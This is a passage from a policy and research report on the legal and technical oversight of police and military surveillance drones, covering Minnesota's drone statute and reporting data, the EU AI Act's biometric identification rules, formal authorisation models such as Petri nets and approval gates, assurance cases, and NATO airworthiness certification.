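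The exception that matters for the village road lets police collect information "from a public area if there is reasonable suspicion of criminal activity". Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard than the probable cause a judge needs to issue a warrant, and the police decide for themselves whether they have it. A tip about weapons moving after dark might be enough. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the exception still applies when the man turns off the road into his own yard, and whether a drone above the road may film the yard.

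The statute's other limits are firmer. Police may not arm a drone, and they may deploy one with face recognition or other biometric matching only if a warrant expressly allows it. They must link every deployment to a case number, record the facts that justified it and name the exception they relied on. They must delete the data within seven days unless it is part of an active criminal investigation. Courts cannot admit evidence against the person filmed if police obtained it in breach of the statute, and anyone wronged can sue.

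Each January, police agencies report how many times they flew without a warrant, with the date and the exception for each flight, and what their drone programme cost. Judges report separately on the warrants they granted or refused. The state publishes both sets of figures in June, which makes it possible to see how the exceptions compare with the rule:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone uses without a warrant | 6,603 | 9,080 |
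| Police agencies reporting | 119 | 135 |
| Warrants sought | 3 | 6 |
| Warrants granted | 3 | 3 |

The police figures for 2024 come from the Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension's *2024 Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2025). Those for 2025 come from DroneXL's summary of the bureau's next report. The warrant figures come from the Minnesota Judicial Branch's *Report to Legislature by the State Court Administrator* (2026) and the 2025 edition of that report.

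Many of the flights without a warrant had little to do with watching suspects. Of the 6,603 in 2024, 2,722 were for training or public relations, 1,725 were for emergencies and 578 were for reconstructing crashes. Police cited reasonable suspicion in a public area for 1,010, which is still more than 300 flights for every warrant, although one warrant can cover several flights.

Use of the suspicion exception seems to be growing quickly where drones wait in docks for emergency calls. Rochester's police made 97 flights without a warrant in 2024, 41 of them on reasonable suspicion. In July 2025 the city approved a contract for two permanently docked drones. Its police reported 1,009 flights for 2025, nearly half of them under the suspicion exception, according to DroneXL. That one city came close to half of the statewide total for 2024.

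Judges refused three of the six applications in 2025, so approval was not automatic, but six cases are too few to show much about how closely judges examine applications. The statute requires judges to report the period of drone use that each warrant allowed, but the state court administrator received no duration for any of the three warrants granted in 2025. For 2024, it received two durations, 10 days and 90 days.

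Lawmakers rewrote the list of exceptions, effective July 2025. The current statute includes exceptions for evidence at imminent risk of destruction and for the active search for a missing person. The 2024 reporting form has no category for either. One of the three warrants in 2024 concerned a missing person, and police would probably not need a warrant for that flight now.

None of these reports shows whom a drone followed. An agency enters the date and the legal ground, so a flight that begins as an emergency and ends with the drone following a bystander may be recorded only as an emergency. Police must document each use, so the case file should contain more, but outsiders do not normally see it.

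### Live identification under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI according to its purpose, and its strictest rules for police concern identifying people. The Act excludes much of this report's subject. Article 2, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses them. The Act therefore does not cover a drone used exclusively for national security, whether an intelligence service or a contractor operates it.

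The word "exclusively" should bring a system back under the Act if police also use it for ordinary crime. In practice, national security may be hard to separate from public security, as one article in Verfassungsblog's series on the Act and security law points out. The series also includes *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024). Arms smuggling past a village, for example, could concern either national or public security, depending on who is buying the weapons.

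Article 5 prohibits police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls narrow. Police may use it to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to locate or identify someone suspected of certain serious crimes, including illicit trafficking in weapons. Each exception applies only if the country has passed a law that allows it.

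Where a country allows it, a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding must authorise each use in advance. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for an "express and specific" authorisation. The authorising body must limit the time, area and people covered to what is strictly necessary, but the Act sets no maximum number of days.

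In a justified emergency, police may start identification without authorisation as long as they request it within 24 hours. If the court refuses, *Article 5* requires them to stop immediately and delete the data and results. This works well for fixed cameras that run for days. Small drones often stay in the air for three hours or less, so officers could finish the flight before they have to request authorisation. A refusal would then come too late to stop the identification, and deletion would be the main remedy.

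Police must also notify the national data protection authority of each use, along with the market surveillance authority, which checks that AI products comply with the Act. The notice must leave out sensitive operational data. The two regulators send yearly reports to the European Commission, which publishes combined figures.

These rules cover only live identification. If the drone records and an officer compares the faces with a database the next day, the Act treats this as "post" identification, which it permits under less strict conditions. Article 26 requires police to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, but they need none for the initial identification of a potential suspect on the basis of verifiable facts linked to the offence. That exemption could cover identifying the man on the road.

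The EU AI Act classes the remote biometric identification systems it allows as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system safely.

As an extra safeguard for remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Few other rules in these laws specify how many people must check a machine's output. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Those services are the most likely to want face recognition on a drone, so how much the rule protects people depends largely on national parliaments.

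The two articles also have different start dates. The prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), from the German occupational safety commission KAN. Article 14 was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed this to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics and migration among the affected fields, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds law enforcement. Until then, the Act does not require a police force that has a judge's permission for live identification to have a second person check a match.

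### Who counts as the pilot

EU aviation law treats human control as a safety matter. Its rules for civil drones cover operation, design and the sharing of airspace with other traffic. Nawaz (2025), in *Towards regulating human oversight*, finds that when drones operate themselves, the rules' definition of "remote pilot" is problematic, their treatment of fully autonomous operations is paradoxical, and their design requirements are inadequate.

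EU law defines a remote pilot as a person who works the flight controls or, when the drone flies automatically, monitors its course and remains able to change it at any time. It defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. A person who cannot intervene does not meet the definition of a remote pilot, so it is unclear who has the pilot's duties. Nawaz proposes revisiting the different human roles and the rules' focus on types of operation.

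Most of the drones discussed here fall outside the EU's basic aviation regulation of 2018, which excludes aircraft on military, customs, police, border control, coastguard, search and rescue, firefighting or similar work for a member state. The exclusion covers work on behalf of a public authority, so it can also apply to a company that flies for a national border service. Member states must still pay due regard to the regulation's safety aims, and may choose to apply some of the EU rules to these flights. Otherwise, national law determines the remote pilot's duties.

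A farmer who films crops with a drone must follow common EU rules on remote pilots, but a police officer filming a village may not have to. Even if the rules applied to the police, they would do little to protect the villagers' privacy, because they exist to prevent crashes. A pilot who can change the drone's course at any time could also use it to follow someone more closely.

### The drone begins to follow one person

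The table shows what the American and EU rules described above require at the moment the tracker locks on to an unidentified man leaving the village on foot at night. Other law may add requirements, particularly national police law and data protection law in Europe.

| Who is flying | Who authorises the tracking | Time limit | Who is told | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS border agents | Nobody for each case; officials approve the kind of use | None | Nobody outside the department | The department's own officials |
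| Minnesota police without a warrant | The police, on reasonable suspicion | None | The state and the public, through a yearly entry for the flight | A court, if the man sues or prosecutors use the video against him |
| Minnesota police with a warrant | A judge | The period the warrant allows | The people named in the warrant, later | The judge, and a court if someone challenges the evidence |
| EU police who follow without identifying | Nobody under the AI Act | None | Nobody | Nobody under the AI Act |
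| EU police who identify him live by his face | A court or independent authority, with up to 24 hours' grace to ask | What is strictly necessary | Two regulators | The authorising body and the regulators |

The sharpest change is between the last two rows. A tracker that only keeps a moving figure in the centre of the picture does not compare faces with a database, so Article 5 does not apply, even if the drone follows a man to his front door. Officers could then read his name off the letterbox, identifying him without biometric identification or the need for a judge's authorisation under the Act.

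The AI Act treats border guards slightly differently from police. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that border authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people, except for checking travel documents. From December 2027, a border drone whose software detects people will therefore generally need the human oversight required by Article 14. The law enforcement part of the list covers uses such as assessing evidence and predicting offences, and simple tracking does not clearly fit any of them. The same software could be high-risk when border guards use it but unregulated by the Act when police use it.

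Minnesota has the better rule for the start of the pursuit, since police must have a reason for the flight and write it down. But if officers launch a drone because of a reported knife fight and its tracker then locks on to a man walking away from it, the statute does not expressly require them to justify following him. A small amendment could require police to make a new entry whenever the drone begins to follow an individual, recording the time, the reason and whether a person or the software started the tracking. This would add little work, since the drone's log could supply the time.

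Requiring a warrant for every such moment would be much harder to defend, because a man fleeing a stabbing could be gone before a judge answered. A compromise based on the EU's urgency rule would let officers start at once and seek approval afterwards if they want to continue, although a drone would need a much shorter limit than 24 hours. A supervisor outside the team could decide after, say, 30 minutes whether the pursuit should go on. Nobody appears to have tested what limit would suit police work.

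### Notice and secrecy

Police and intelligence services object to telling people that they are under surveillance. If a man carrying weapons by road learns that a drone is following him, he will abandon the weapons or go home, and he may warn his suppliers.

The risk of warning a suspect is a good argument against telling him beforehand, but a much weaker one against telling a court or regulator, since neither has any reason to warn him. To protect secrecy, the EU's rule on live identification keeps sensitive operational data out of the notice to the regulator. But a regulator who learns only that police used face recognition under a certain exception cannot judge whether they chose the right man. Giving the regulator the power to inspect the full file in confidence would be a stronger check and would reveal no more to the suspect.

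Minnesota's law is an example of delayed notice. A drone warrant stays sealed for 90 days or until police achieve its purpose, whichever comes first. The judge must have the people named in it notified within 90 days of its unsealing. The notice gives the dates and states whether police collected any information. People named in a refused application should also receive notice of the refusal. The prosecutor can ask to keep the papers out of the public file for longer, but must persuade a judge that disclosure would endanger someone or severely hamper an investigation.

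A suspect can learn even less from the yearly counts. DroneXL notes that flights without a warrant nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025 while agencies reported every one, so it is hard to argue that reporting duties stop police from using drones. The increase does not rule out that publication harmed some cases.

The objection is stronger for intelligence work. A criminal investigation normally ends in a charge or a closed file, after which notice does limited damage. An intelligence service may watch a smuggling network for years, and a letter to one former target could reveal its methods to the others. Secrecy probably limits the service to notifying an outside reviewer in confidence. The DHS waiver power does not require even that. Secrecy cannot explain the omission, because the department could confidentially notify a congressional committee or its inspector general.

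If only a regulator is notified, the person followed also has no practical way to complain. Minnesota lets people sue over unlawful drone use, but someone who never learns of a flight will not sue. The statute requires individual notice only for people named in a warrant or an application. In 2025 that meant six applications, compared with 9,080 flights.

If the duty to notify were extended to everyone a drone follows, police would first have to identify most of them, perhaps with the same face recognition that the law restricts. A workable duty would cover people whom the police have already identified and deliberately followed. For everyone else, deleting the video promptly is likely to be better protection than a notification letter.

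## Formal models of authorisation and oversight

Many rules on surveillance drones depend on phrases such as "appropriate" judgement or "strictly necessary" limits, and nobody can tell from a flight log whether a flight met them. A formal model replaces such phrases with conditions that a mission either passes or fails. It also sets the order in which the conditions must be met, so that, for example, a drone cannot take off before someone approves the flight.

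### Control before, during and after a flight

Verdiesen and colleagues start from accountability, which they define, following Mark Bovens, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliamentary committee. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. To judge that conduct, the forum must be able to find out what the drone and its operators did.

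Their framework looks for means of control in three layers. The technical layer is the machine, which compares its results with its goal and corrects itself. The socio-technical layer covers the people who use the machine and their power over what it does. The governance layer consists of the institutions that supervise those people. Each layer needs some form of control before, during and after the flight, which makes nine combinations. Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a doctoral thesis, describes what belongs in each:

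| Layer | Before the flight | During the flight | After the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Institutions settle who must answer to whom | Gap: no institution oversees the system | A forum demands an account and can impose sanctions |
| Socio-technical | Operators set limits on what the drone may do | Gap: operators do not control its individual actions | Operators examine what it did and account for it |
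| Technical | The drone receives its goal and its limits | A feedback loop compares results with the goal | People can check the output, such as the path flown |

Both gaps occur during the flight. In the governance layer, a literature review found no process by which an institution oversees a system while it operates. In the socio-technical layer, the gap appears when the drone becomes autonomous, because a person still sets the goal but the drone chooses how to reach it. On the village road, the drone would choose its route inside the approved area. If the tracker can start by itself, the drone would also choose whom to follow.

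The Dutch armed forces partly fill the governance gap when they use weapons. Verdiesen places the targeting process in this gap because commanders use it to plan and direct attacks during an operation. However, no independent institution monitors the process. After each use of a weapon, the unit files an after-action report, which the military police pass to the public prosecutor. Filming a road from an unarmed drone would not by itself require such a report.

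### Turning a value into a test

To fill the gaps, Verdiesen and colleagues adapt the Glass Box, a method by Aler Tubella and others for monitoring AI systems. The method treats the drone as a black box, checking only its inputs, such as the map and the limits, and its outputs, such as the path flown and the data collected. The checks leave out the software because manufacturers often keep it secret and the people who must act on the results may lack the training to examine it.

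The method begins with interpretation. Commanders, operators and ideally lawyers take a value and break it down into norms, then break each norm into more concrete ones, until they reach something they can observe. Each link has the form "X counts as Y in this context". For lawfulness, part of the chain might be:

1. Every position in the flight log lies outside the restricted zone.
2. That counts as avoiding the zone.
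3. Avoiding the zone counts as obeying one of the flight rules.
4. Obeying all the flight rules counts, for this mission, as flying lawfully.

In the next step, observation, someone compares the first statement with the log and marks it true or false, and the result is then passed up the chain. Norms can apply to the operators as well as the drone, for example by requiring operators to obtain approval or review the images. Some checks take a long time, so an organisation may run them on a random sample of flights or replace the norm with one that is easier to check.

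People choose the "counts as" links, and they can disagree about them. A commander might decide that keeping a drone above 100 metres counts as respecting the villagers' privacy. The log can show that the drone did so, but a villager whose yard is in the picture may still reject the link. The method cannot settle that dispute, but it shows exactly where the two disagree. It also requires new norms for each new context, so a chain written for finding lost hikers would not automatically cover following smugglers.

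A norm can also change meaning when it is turned into a test. In a thought experiment by Verdiesen, an armed drone may attack only if its face recognition is at least 99% confident. It finds three people and matches them to an enemy group with confidences of 97%, 100% and 100%. The drone attacks because its software tests the average, which is exactly 99%, instead of testing each person's score. Auditors discover the mistake later. The same mistake in a surveillance drone could put an innocent man on a watch list because his companions were easy to recognise.

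Experts may disagree about what such a number means. When Verdiesen asked a panel to compare versions of the scenario, a computer vision expert considered 99% too uncertain, while military participants thought adding the figure made the system more reliable.

### Petri nets

Verdiesen and colleagues model the steps before and after a surveillance flight as a Petri net, a kind of diagram for processes in which several things may happen at once. Places, usually drawn as circles, stand for conditions such as "mission approved", and a token in a place means that its condition holds. Transitions, usually drawn as boxes, stand for events such as "launch". Arrows connect places to transitions and transitions to places.

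A transition can happen, or "fire", only if every place with an arrow leading to it holds enough tokens. It then removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places its own arrows lead to. If M(p) is the number of tokens in place p, firing transition t changes it to

M′(p) = M(p) − I(p,t) + O(p,t),

where I(p,t) is the number of tokens that t takes from p and O(p,t) is the number that it adds. The transition may fire only if M(p) is at least I(p,t) for every place p.

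Suppose "launch" needs one token from "mission approved" and one from "drone available". If headquarters has approved two missions but has one drone, the first launch uses up the only drone token. The second mission waits until the drone returns and its token goes back to "drone available".

In a coloured Petri net, tokens carry data, called "colours". An approval token might hold a mission number, the name of the approver and an expiry time. A transition can have a guard, which is a condition on this data. For example, "launch" might require the mission number on the approval to match the one on the flight plan, so that an approval for one mission cannot authorise another.

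### A surveillance flight that fails

The surveillance model draws on conversations with experts at the Dutch Ministry of Defence and on an American military handbook for drones. Its three norms are the flight's boundaries: the area of operations, the restricted zone and the electronic warfare threat, such as a jammer that blocks radio and navigation signals.

Imagine the village road on a map marked in kilometres, with these limits:

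- The area of operations runs from 0 to 4 along the road and from 0 to 2 across it.
- The restricted zone is a circle with a radius of 0.5 km around a clinic at (3, 1.5).
- The jammer affects a circle with a radius of 0.4 km around (1, 1.6).

If a check fails in the planning part of the net, the process goes back a step. The planner then requests the missing map or area boundaries, or replans the mission because of bad weather. Once every check succeeds, the planner calculates a path, here a straight line 0.5 km from the lower edge of the map. The path passes 1 km from the clinic and 1.1 km from the jammer, so it meets all three norms. The commander approves the mission, the team requests a drone from the pool, and the drone takes off.

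During the flight, a lorry turns off the road and the drone leaves its path to get a better view. Its log includes the positions (2.5, 0.5), (2.8, 0.9) and (3.0, 1.2) before it returns to the road. The second position is about 0.63 km from the clinic, outside the restricted zone, but the third is 0.3 km away, inside the zone. The flight complies with the norms on the area and the jammer but violates the one on the restricted zone.

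After the drone lands, an evaluator compares the flight with the three norms and, in parallel, with the planned path. The two checks can give different results. If the drone had turned back at the second position, it would have deviated from its path without breaking a norm. It could also have broken a norm while following its path if the planner had misplaced the clinic on the map. Both results go into the debrief report, which planners can use for the next mission.

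The test depends on how accurately and how often the log records the drone's position. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second and records its position every ten seconds leaves gaps of 150 metres, enough to cut across the edge of a zone without the log showing it. A jammer could also disrupt satellite navigation and make the recorded positions wrong, so the log is least reliable in the area the drone must avoid under the third norm.

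Verdiesen and colleagues call the model a toy example. It leaves out privacy and some steps of real mission planning. It strengthens the checks before and after the flight, but because it assumes no contact with the drone while it is airborne, it leaves the flight itself without oversight and closes neither of the gaps that motivated it.

The thesis also treats the drone as the actor whose conduct the debrief should discuss. That does not fit Bovens's definition, because a drone cannot justify its conduct or suffer consequences. Someone has to answer for the detour to the clinic, perhaps the commander who approved the mission or the company that wrote the software, but the model does not specify who.

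No one has shown that the net itself is sound either. A researcher could test this by computing its state space, which is every combination of tokens the net can reach, and looking for one in which a drone is flying without an approved mission. Verdiesen proposes this check and a review by drone experts but did neither, and lists the lack of formal validation as a limitation of the research. Even if the check found no such combination, it would show only that approval comes before take-off in the model, not that real crews follow the model.

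### Norms that depend on judgement

*Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, a master's thesis by Schipper (2025), compares the framework and the Glass Box with Dutch army practice. It draws on eleven interviews, mostly with Dutch policymakers, legal advisers, commanders and military AI specialists, and including one with a Ukrainian drone commander. The questions concerned lethal autonomous weapons, so the answers apply only indirectly to unarmed drones. Schipper reports that humans still mainly controlled the Dutch army's drone surveillance, and that the army was studying how much of it to automate.

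The interviews suggest that the framework is better for finding gaps than for filling them. The Glass Box was difficult to apply to norms that depend on judgement, such as whether the harm from an attack is proportionate to its military value. One interviewee said he would accept more collateral damage for a very important target than for a minor one, and that a device cannot make that assessment. Surveillance involves similar judgements, so a planner cannot mark the limits of proportionate surveillance on a map in the way they can mark a restricted zone. For example, filming a family's yard for an hour may be justified to find a lorry full of weapons but not to find one carrying untaxed cigarettes.

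Other limits are easier to turn into tests. A former officer who now works in the drone industry described how a commander could restrict an autonomous weapon to a specific area, time and set of targets, and require a report and human approval first. The same limits would suit a surveillance drone. For example, an evaluator could use the log and the video to check compliance with the norm "Follow only the grey lorry, inside this area, until 22:00".

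Schipper also concludes that oversight requires at least partly opening the black box, which the Glass Box leaves closed. A military programmer wanted decisions to follow explicit if-then rules, so that people could later check which threshold led to which action. He would use neural networks to recognise objects in images but not to decide what to do about them. A closed box is good enough for the three norms of the surveillance model, since the drone's path shows whether it entered the zone. But if the tracker chose the wrong man, investigators would need a record from inside the software to find out why.

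The interviews also cast doubt on the debrief. Dutch units must write an after-action report after every engagement, but one interviewee said that some do this very well and others do not. Another said that soldiers may feel that reporting truthfully means turning in a comrade. After a Dutch air strike on Hawija in Iraq, the first reports gave the collateral damage as "none" when "unknown" would have been accurate, and it later emerged that civilians had died. A debrief form for drones should therefore allow each norm to be marked as met, broken or not checked, and a coloured token could carry any of these answers.

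### Approval that expires

In the Dutch surveillance model, a person approves the whole mission once. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni et al., 2026) models a narrower approval that covers one target for a few seconds. Its scenario is interception, not surveillance. In a simulation, two drones and a ground vehicle protect a 400-by-400-metre stretch of coast from a small hostile drone that flies in from the sea.

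The software is a running version of a coloured Petri net, with a separate program for each transition. Its tokens carry time stamps and expire. A mission has to pass through these stages:

1. Radar and a detector of radio signals must both point to a drone within three seconds of each other. This makes the object a candidate.
2. A camera must confirm the candidate within three seconds. This creates a confirmed threat, which is valid for ten seconds.
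3. A supervisor approves action against that particular threat. The approval is valid for 15 seconds.
4. If the threat and its approval are valid at the same moment, the software releases a mission. One drone intercepts the intruder and the ground vehicle observes.

Each command carries a record of the mission and observations behind it, and of which supervisor approved it. A similar record for the village road would let an investigator trace any pursuit back to a decision.

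Borghoff and colleagues ran 60 simulations in which no mission should start, to test whether the software would release one anyway. In 20 of them, the radio detector labelled the intruder as probable civilian traffic, and the software never created a candidate. In another 20, the camera's confirmation arrived too late, and no confirmed threat followed. In the last 20, the software registered an average of 43 confirmed threats per run, but the supervisor refused and no mission was released.

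None of the 60 runs produced a mission. A mission did follow in all 60 of the main runs in which the supervisor approved one, so the software was able to produce missions. With only 20 runs of each type, the true failure rate for any one type could still be as high as about 16% at 95% confidence. The runs also included only one intruder, so they did not test whether approval for one target could release a mission against another, which is probably the more important test for a drone above a village full of people.

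A mission always followed when the supervisor approved after 0, 5 or 10 seconds, but never after 20 seconds, because the intruder had left the camera's view and the threat had expired after about 18.5 seconds. The time limits therefore prevent a late approval from starting a mission based on old evidence. On the village road, a similar limit would stop a team from starting to follow someone at ten o'clock using an approval based on a sighting at nine.

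A short limit on the lifetime of evidence also leaves the supervisor less time to think. Borghoff and colleagues recommend setting the limit according to how long the decision is likely to take. The supervisor in their simulation was a script that decided after a preset delay, so the simulation could not test whether a person would judge well under time pressure.

One approval can also release several missions. The software checks the approval token without removing it, so it can issue a new mission each time the sensors reconfirm the threat. In an early version, every new mission had a new number, and the program that assigned drones treated each one as a separate task. As the intruder moved, the nearest drone changed, so both drones received orders to intercept it and they collided. The researchers fixed this by assigning each target only once.

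A rule on following people would have to settle the same question. If an approval remains valid for ten minutes, a drone might lose sight of a man behind a barn and then resume following him under the same approval, or a second drone might start following him too. Using up the approval at the first start would prevent both, but the team leader would then have to approve again every time the drone lost sight of the man. A reasonable compromise might be to let the same drone resume within the time limit but require a new approval for a second drone.

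### A separate gate

Checks inside the mission software are of little use if an attacker or a fault can bypass them. Engineers therefore add runtime assurance, a simple, separately trusted monitor that blocks or overrides unsafe commands during operation. An early form is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller backs up a complex one. ASTM F3269 is a published standard for runtime assurance in drones.

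In the coastal simulation, each vehicle has a safety board that checks for nearby obstacles, excessive tilt and a low battery. At first, the board sent its results to the "worker", the program that steers the vehicle, and relied on the worker to act on them. Borghoff and colleagues then tampered with the worker so that it ignored the results and flew the drone towards a building. The drone crashed in all ten runs, at almost 5 metres per second. They repeated the test with an independent gate that passed the worker's commands to the autopilot only if the board had validated them. In all ten runs, the drone stopped about 6 metres from the building.

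The gate protects against crashes but does not check whether anyone has authorised the mission. In another test, the researchers inserted a forged mission after the approval stage. The software accepted it and sent a drone towards a building without anyone's authorisation. The safety board stopped the drone only because the building was in the way. It would not have stopped a drone following a man across an open field on a forged order. To enforce authorisation, the gate would also have to check for a valid approval and detect forged ones.

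Forged evidence is harder to stop. When the researchers fed the system false radar, radio and camera observations, it confirmed a nonexistent threat in every run. A mission always followed if the supervisor approved and never if the supervisor refused. Human approval was the last barrier, but it would be a weak one if the supervisor could see only the same false evidence.

Time limits also depend on a reliable clock. When the researchers froze the safety board's clock, the board kept relying on sensors that had stopped sending data. They did not test approvals with a frozen clock, but an approval that expires after 15 seconds might never expire if the clock stops.

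The design calls for an analogue safety board, made of physical circuits that an attacker cannot reach through software. In the simulation, however, the board was a program on the same computer as everything else. The experiments therefore support the logic of a separate gate but do not show that it would survive an attack on the whole computer. Borghoff and colleagues say that demonstrating this requires separate hardware.

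### An assurance case for following people

An assurance case can combine these kinds of evidence to support one claim. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) study how to record "defeaters", facts or events that would weaken or invalidate such a claim. For example, unexpected turbulence higher up is a defeater for the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The researchers found that some published defeaters amount to little more than "unless it doesn't work", which gives an engineer nothing to investigate.

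Suppose the claim for the village road is that the drone follows no person without the team leader's authorisation. The case might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| "Following" has a testable definition, such as keeping the camera on one person for more than ten seconds | Reviewers apply it to recorded flights and reach the same answers | The drone hovers over a man's house and waits for him, which the definition misses |
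| The tracker stays off until someone approves following that person | A state-space check of the model, and test flights with approvals that are missing, late or for someone else | The drone's software differs from the model |
| The approval covers only that person and expires on time | Trials in which people cross paths or walk behind buildings, and tests with a faulty clock | The tracker switches to someone else, or the clock stops |
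| A separate gate blocks tracking without approval | Tests with a tampered tracker and forged approvals | The tracker can control the camera without going through the gate |
| The team leader personally considers each request | Login records, and experiments with team leaders | Team members share a password, or the leader approves out of habit |
| After a lost link, tracking stops when the approval expires | Flights in which testers cut the link | The pre-set instructions keep the camera on its last target |
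| The records are complete | Someone outside the team compares the log with the video and flight path | The team deletes the video before the comparison |

An airworthiness certificate would add little to this case, because a drone can fly safely while following the wrong person. The coastal simulation partly supports the steps on approval, expiry and the gate, but it modelled interception, with a single target. The surveillance model provides a way to compare records with norms. Neither addresses the definition of following, which every other step relies on.

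Gohar and colleagues propose a card for each defeater that answers six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. For a tracker that switches to another person, the card might read as follows:

- **What:** The defeater affects the step that ties the approval to one person.
- **Why:** The team leader has approved following one man, and the drone is now following another.
- **Who:** A tracking engineer and an experienced drone operator reviewed the problem.
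- **When:** It occurs when two people pass close to each other.
- **Where:** It affects the tracking software when it uses a thermal camera at night, when people look alike.
- **How:** The tracker stops and asks for a new approval when it is no longer sure whom it is following. It may still be confidently wrong.

The card makes it harder to dismiss the problem with a general assurance that the tracker is accurate. But it does not prevent what Gohar and colleagues call defeater hacking, in which a developer fills the file with minor problems and leaves out the serious ones. Outside reviewers should therefore be able to add cards that the developer must answer.

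Manual following is probably the hardest defeater to deal with. An operator with a joystick can keep the camera on a woman walking home without turning on the tracker, so the software has no request to block and no start time to record. The organisation could narrow its claim to "the tracker follows no person without authorisation", which is easier to prove but protects people less. It could instead run software on all the video to detect when the camera stays on one person. That would catch the operator but also mean analysing the movements of everyone in the picture.

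The last row of the table conflicts with Minnesota's seven-day deletion rule, which protects the people in the video but leaves an auditor who comes a month later with nothing to compare with the log. An outside reviewer could check a random sample of flights within the seven days. The police could then delete the video on time and keep only the reviewer's findings and a record of when the tracker was on.

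## Airworthiness certification and operational testing

Armed forces already put their larger drones through two formal examinations. In airworthiness certification, a regulator decides whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly over people and near other aircraft. In operational testing, military crews use the drone under realistic conditions to find out whether it does its job. These examinations mainly cover crash risk and performance, so a drone can pass both without anyone checking who can make it follow a person.

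### What an airworthiness certificate covers

Allied regulators can certify large drones against NATO's *STANAG 4671*, first published in 2009. The standard applies mainly to fixed-wing military drones of 150 to 20,000 kg that regularly share airspace with other aircraft, although a regulator may choose to apply it to lighter drones. A drone that meets the standard should get faster approval to fly in other NATO countries that have ratified it. Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, accepts the third edition.

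NATO adapted the requirements from European rules for light aircraft. Because a drone carries nobody, engineers rate each possible failure by the harm it could do to people on the ground. The rating also determines how rigorously the developer must build and check the software. The first edition sets these levels for software that could cause the outcome by itself:

| Severity | Worst credible outcome | Software level |
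|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | An uncontrolled flight or crash that could kill someone | B |
| Hazardous | A forced landing that may destroy the drone, with no death expected | C |
| Major | An emergency landing at a site chosen in advance, with no serious injury expected | D |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | E |
| No safety effect | None | E |

If a drone's tracking software locks on to the wrong person but the drone keeps flying normally, the failure falls in the lowest severity category for airworthiness. The software therefore needs only the lowest level of assurance.

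The standard also excludes the operation of the payload, such as a camera, unless it could endanger the aircraft. It also does not cover crew training, deliberate interference with the control link, or flight in which the crew cannot predict the drone's actions. The current version, NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019), has the same exclusions and adds cybersecurity. NATO expects national authorities to cover most of these matters through other approvals.

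Some of the safety requirements would still help an overseer. In the first edition, the crew must be able to intervene at any time in flight, except in cases such as a lost link or the last moments of landing. The flight manual must contain an approved plan for a lost link, and audible and visual signals must alert the crew when the link fails. The American policies described earlier set no such requirement. However, the plan covers where the aircraft goes but not the use of its camera, and the standard leaves the payload's data link to other rules.

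The control station must also have a voice recorder, which might capture a spoken order to follow someone. A regulator may require a data recorder, but it needs to hold only the last three hours of a long flight. This recorder covers the control link, so it could miss a tracking command sent over a separate payload link.

### Protector and Euro Hawk

Protector is a large British drone that can carry weapons and will replace the Reaper. The UK's Military Aviation Authority gave it a type certificate on 29 April 2025. This was the first such certificate for a large drone based on compliance with STANAG 4671, according to the manufacturer's announcement in *UK issues MTC for RAF's Protector RG Mk1* (ADS, 2025). *Protector receives Military Type Certification ahead of entry into UK service* (Jennings, 2025) reports that the Royal Air Force plans to fly 16 of them and may now do so without geographic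 restrictions, even over crowded areas.

The certificate came later than planned. In November 2023 the Ministry of Defence told Janes (2023) that it hoped to receive the certificate in 2024. Defence Industry Europe's *Protector RG Mk1 enters service* describes further tests planned even with the certificate in place, for the summer after the aircraft entered service.

Certification problems can end a surveillance programme. In 2013, Germany cancelled Euro Hawk, a version of the Global Hawk meant to intercept electronic signals, because it was difficult to certify. A regulator can therefore ground a surveillance drone, but only for safety reasons.

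### How many clean hours?

Under the NATO standard, no single failure should have a catastrophic effect. Engineers also set a maximum rate for each kind of failure. If current technology cannot meet those individual targets, the standard instead allows a combined rate for all catastrophic failures of no more than one per 100,000 flight hours.

Flying alone can hardly prove such a rate. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

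e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

A drone type needs about 30,000 flight hours without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 hours. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 hours. Showing that it meets NATO's fallback figure from flight hours alone would take 300,000 hours without a failure. A fleet of 16 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would need almost two years to reach 30,000 hours and almost 19 years to reach 300,000.

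Certifiers rely heavily on analysis. Engineers list what each part does and how it can fail, then combine the probabilities. If two flight computers each fail independently once in 1,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. The same programming error in both computers would invalidate that calculation, so the NATO standard also calls for an analysis of common causes of failure.

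Test hours lose value when the drone or its surroundings change:

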